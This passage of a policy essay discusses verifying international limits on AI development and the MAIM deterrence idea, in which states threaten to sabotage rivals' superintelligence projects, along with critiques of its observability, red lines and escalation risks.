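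The 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban ran into a similar problem. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the harm from exposing secrets. If a government thought this harm was as large as the monitoring cost, the total would double, and in Gan's main example the agreement could not start. Equipment that confirms compliance and reveals nothing else would therefore be very valuable. Daley says researchers have reduced such leaks in a few narrow tests, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a determined state.

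Inspectors also have to discover a forbidden training run before the developer copies the finished model. If they discover it later, Daley writes, they have provided "information, not a warning". Inspectors can seal undeclared uranium when they find it, but they can't seal a model that has already been copied, so checks during training would be much more useful than an annual audit.

### Sabotage as a preventive strike

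A government that detected a dash for advanced AI could restart its own programme, as in Gan's model, or attack its rival's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects governments to attack, and calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If either the United States or China seemed about to gain control of superintelligence, the other would sabotage the project. Each would know this and so have less reason to seek that control. The attacks could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

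The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. But MAIM depends on acting before the rival succeeds, so it is more like the bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A state that would attack a rival's AI project has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. The United States might mistakenly attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud-computing service. Rivals might also miss a laboratory's discovery of a much better algorithm that needs no new buildings. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American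 officials in January 2025, although they had been following Chinese AI closely.

Arnold also worries that if each government expects the other to attack as soon as it gets close to advanced AI, each has a reason to attack first. Schelling feared the same thing among disarmed nuclear powers racing to rearm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also count preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

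Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They think agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would make the situation more stable. Their main red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They say most forecasts allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would be long enough to intervene.

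MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this red line too late and too hard to see, because companies are automating research gradually. It also finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would prohibit far more ordinary activity.

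Sabotage may also gain too little time. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier one if an attacker corrupts their work. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Bombing would do more damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, so they are more exposed than Iran's deepest tunnels. But bombing them would not destroy the researchers' knowledge or the copies of their models stored elsewhere, much as the bombing of Iran left its enriched uranium unaccounted for.

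Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a country which stops its programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may carry on and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a country down, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres. The threat might also push developers towards less dangerous methods.

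The nuclear cases suggest that a threat to attack data centres would be most believable against the countries least likely to reach a dangerous level of AI first. None of the countries whose nuclear sites Israel bombed had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China are the most likely to reach that level first, and either could answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. Small-scale sabotage between them is quite plausible because it is deniable, but it would probably cause only a delay. A smaller country has weaker means of retaliation and fewer data centres, so a great power might be willing to destroy them all. Visible progress towards advanced AI could then be as dangerous for that country as uranium enrichment was for Iran.
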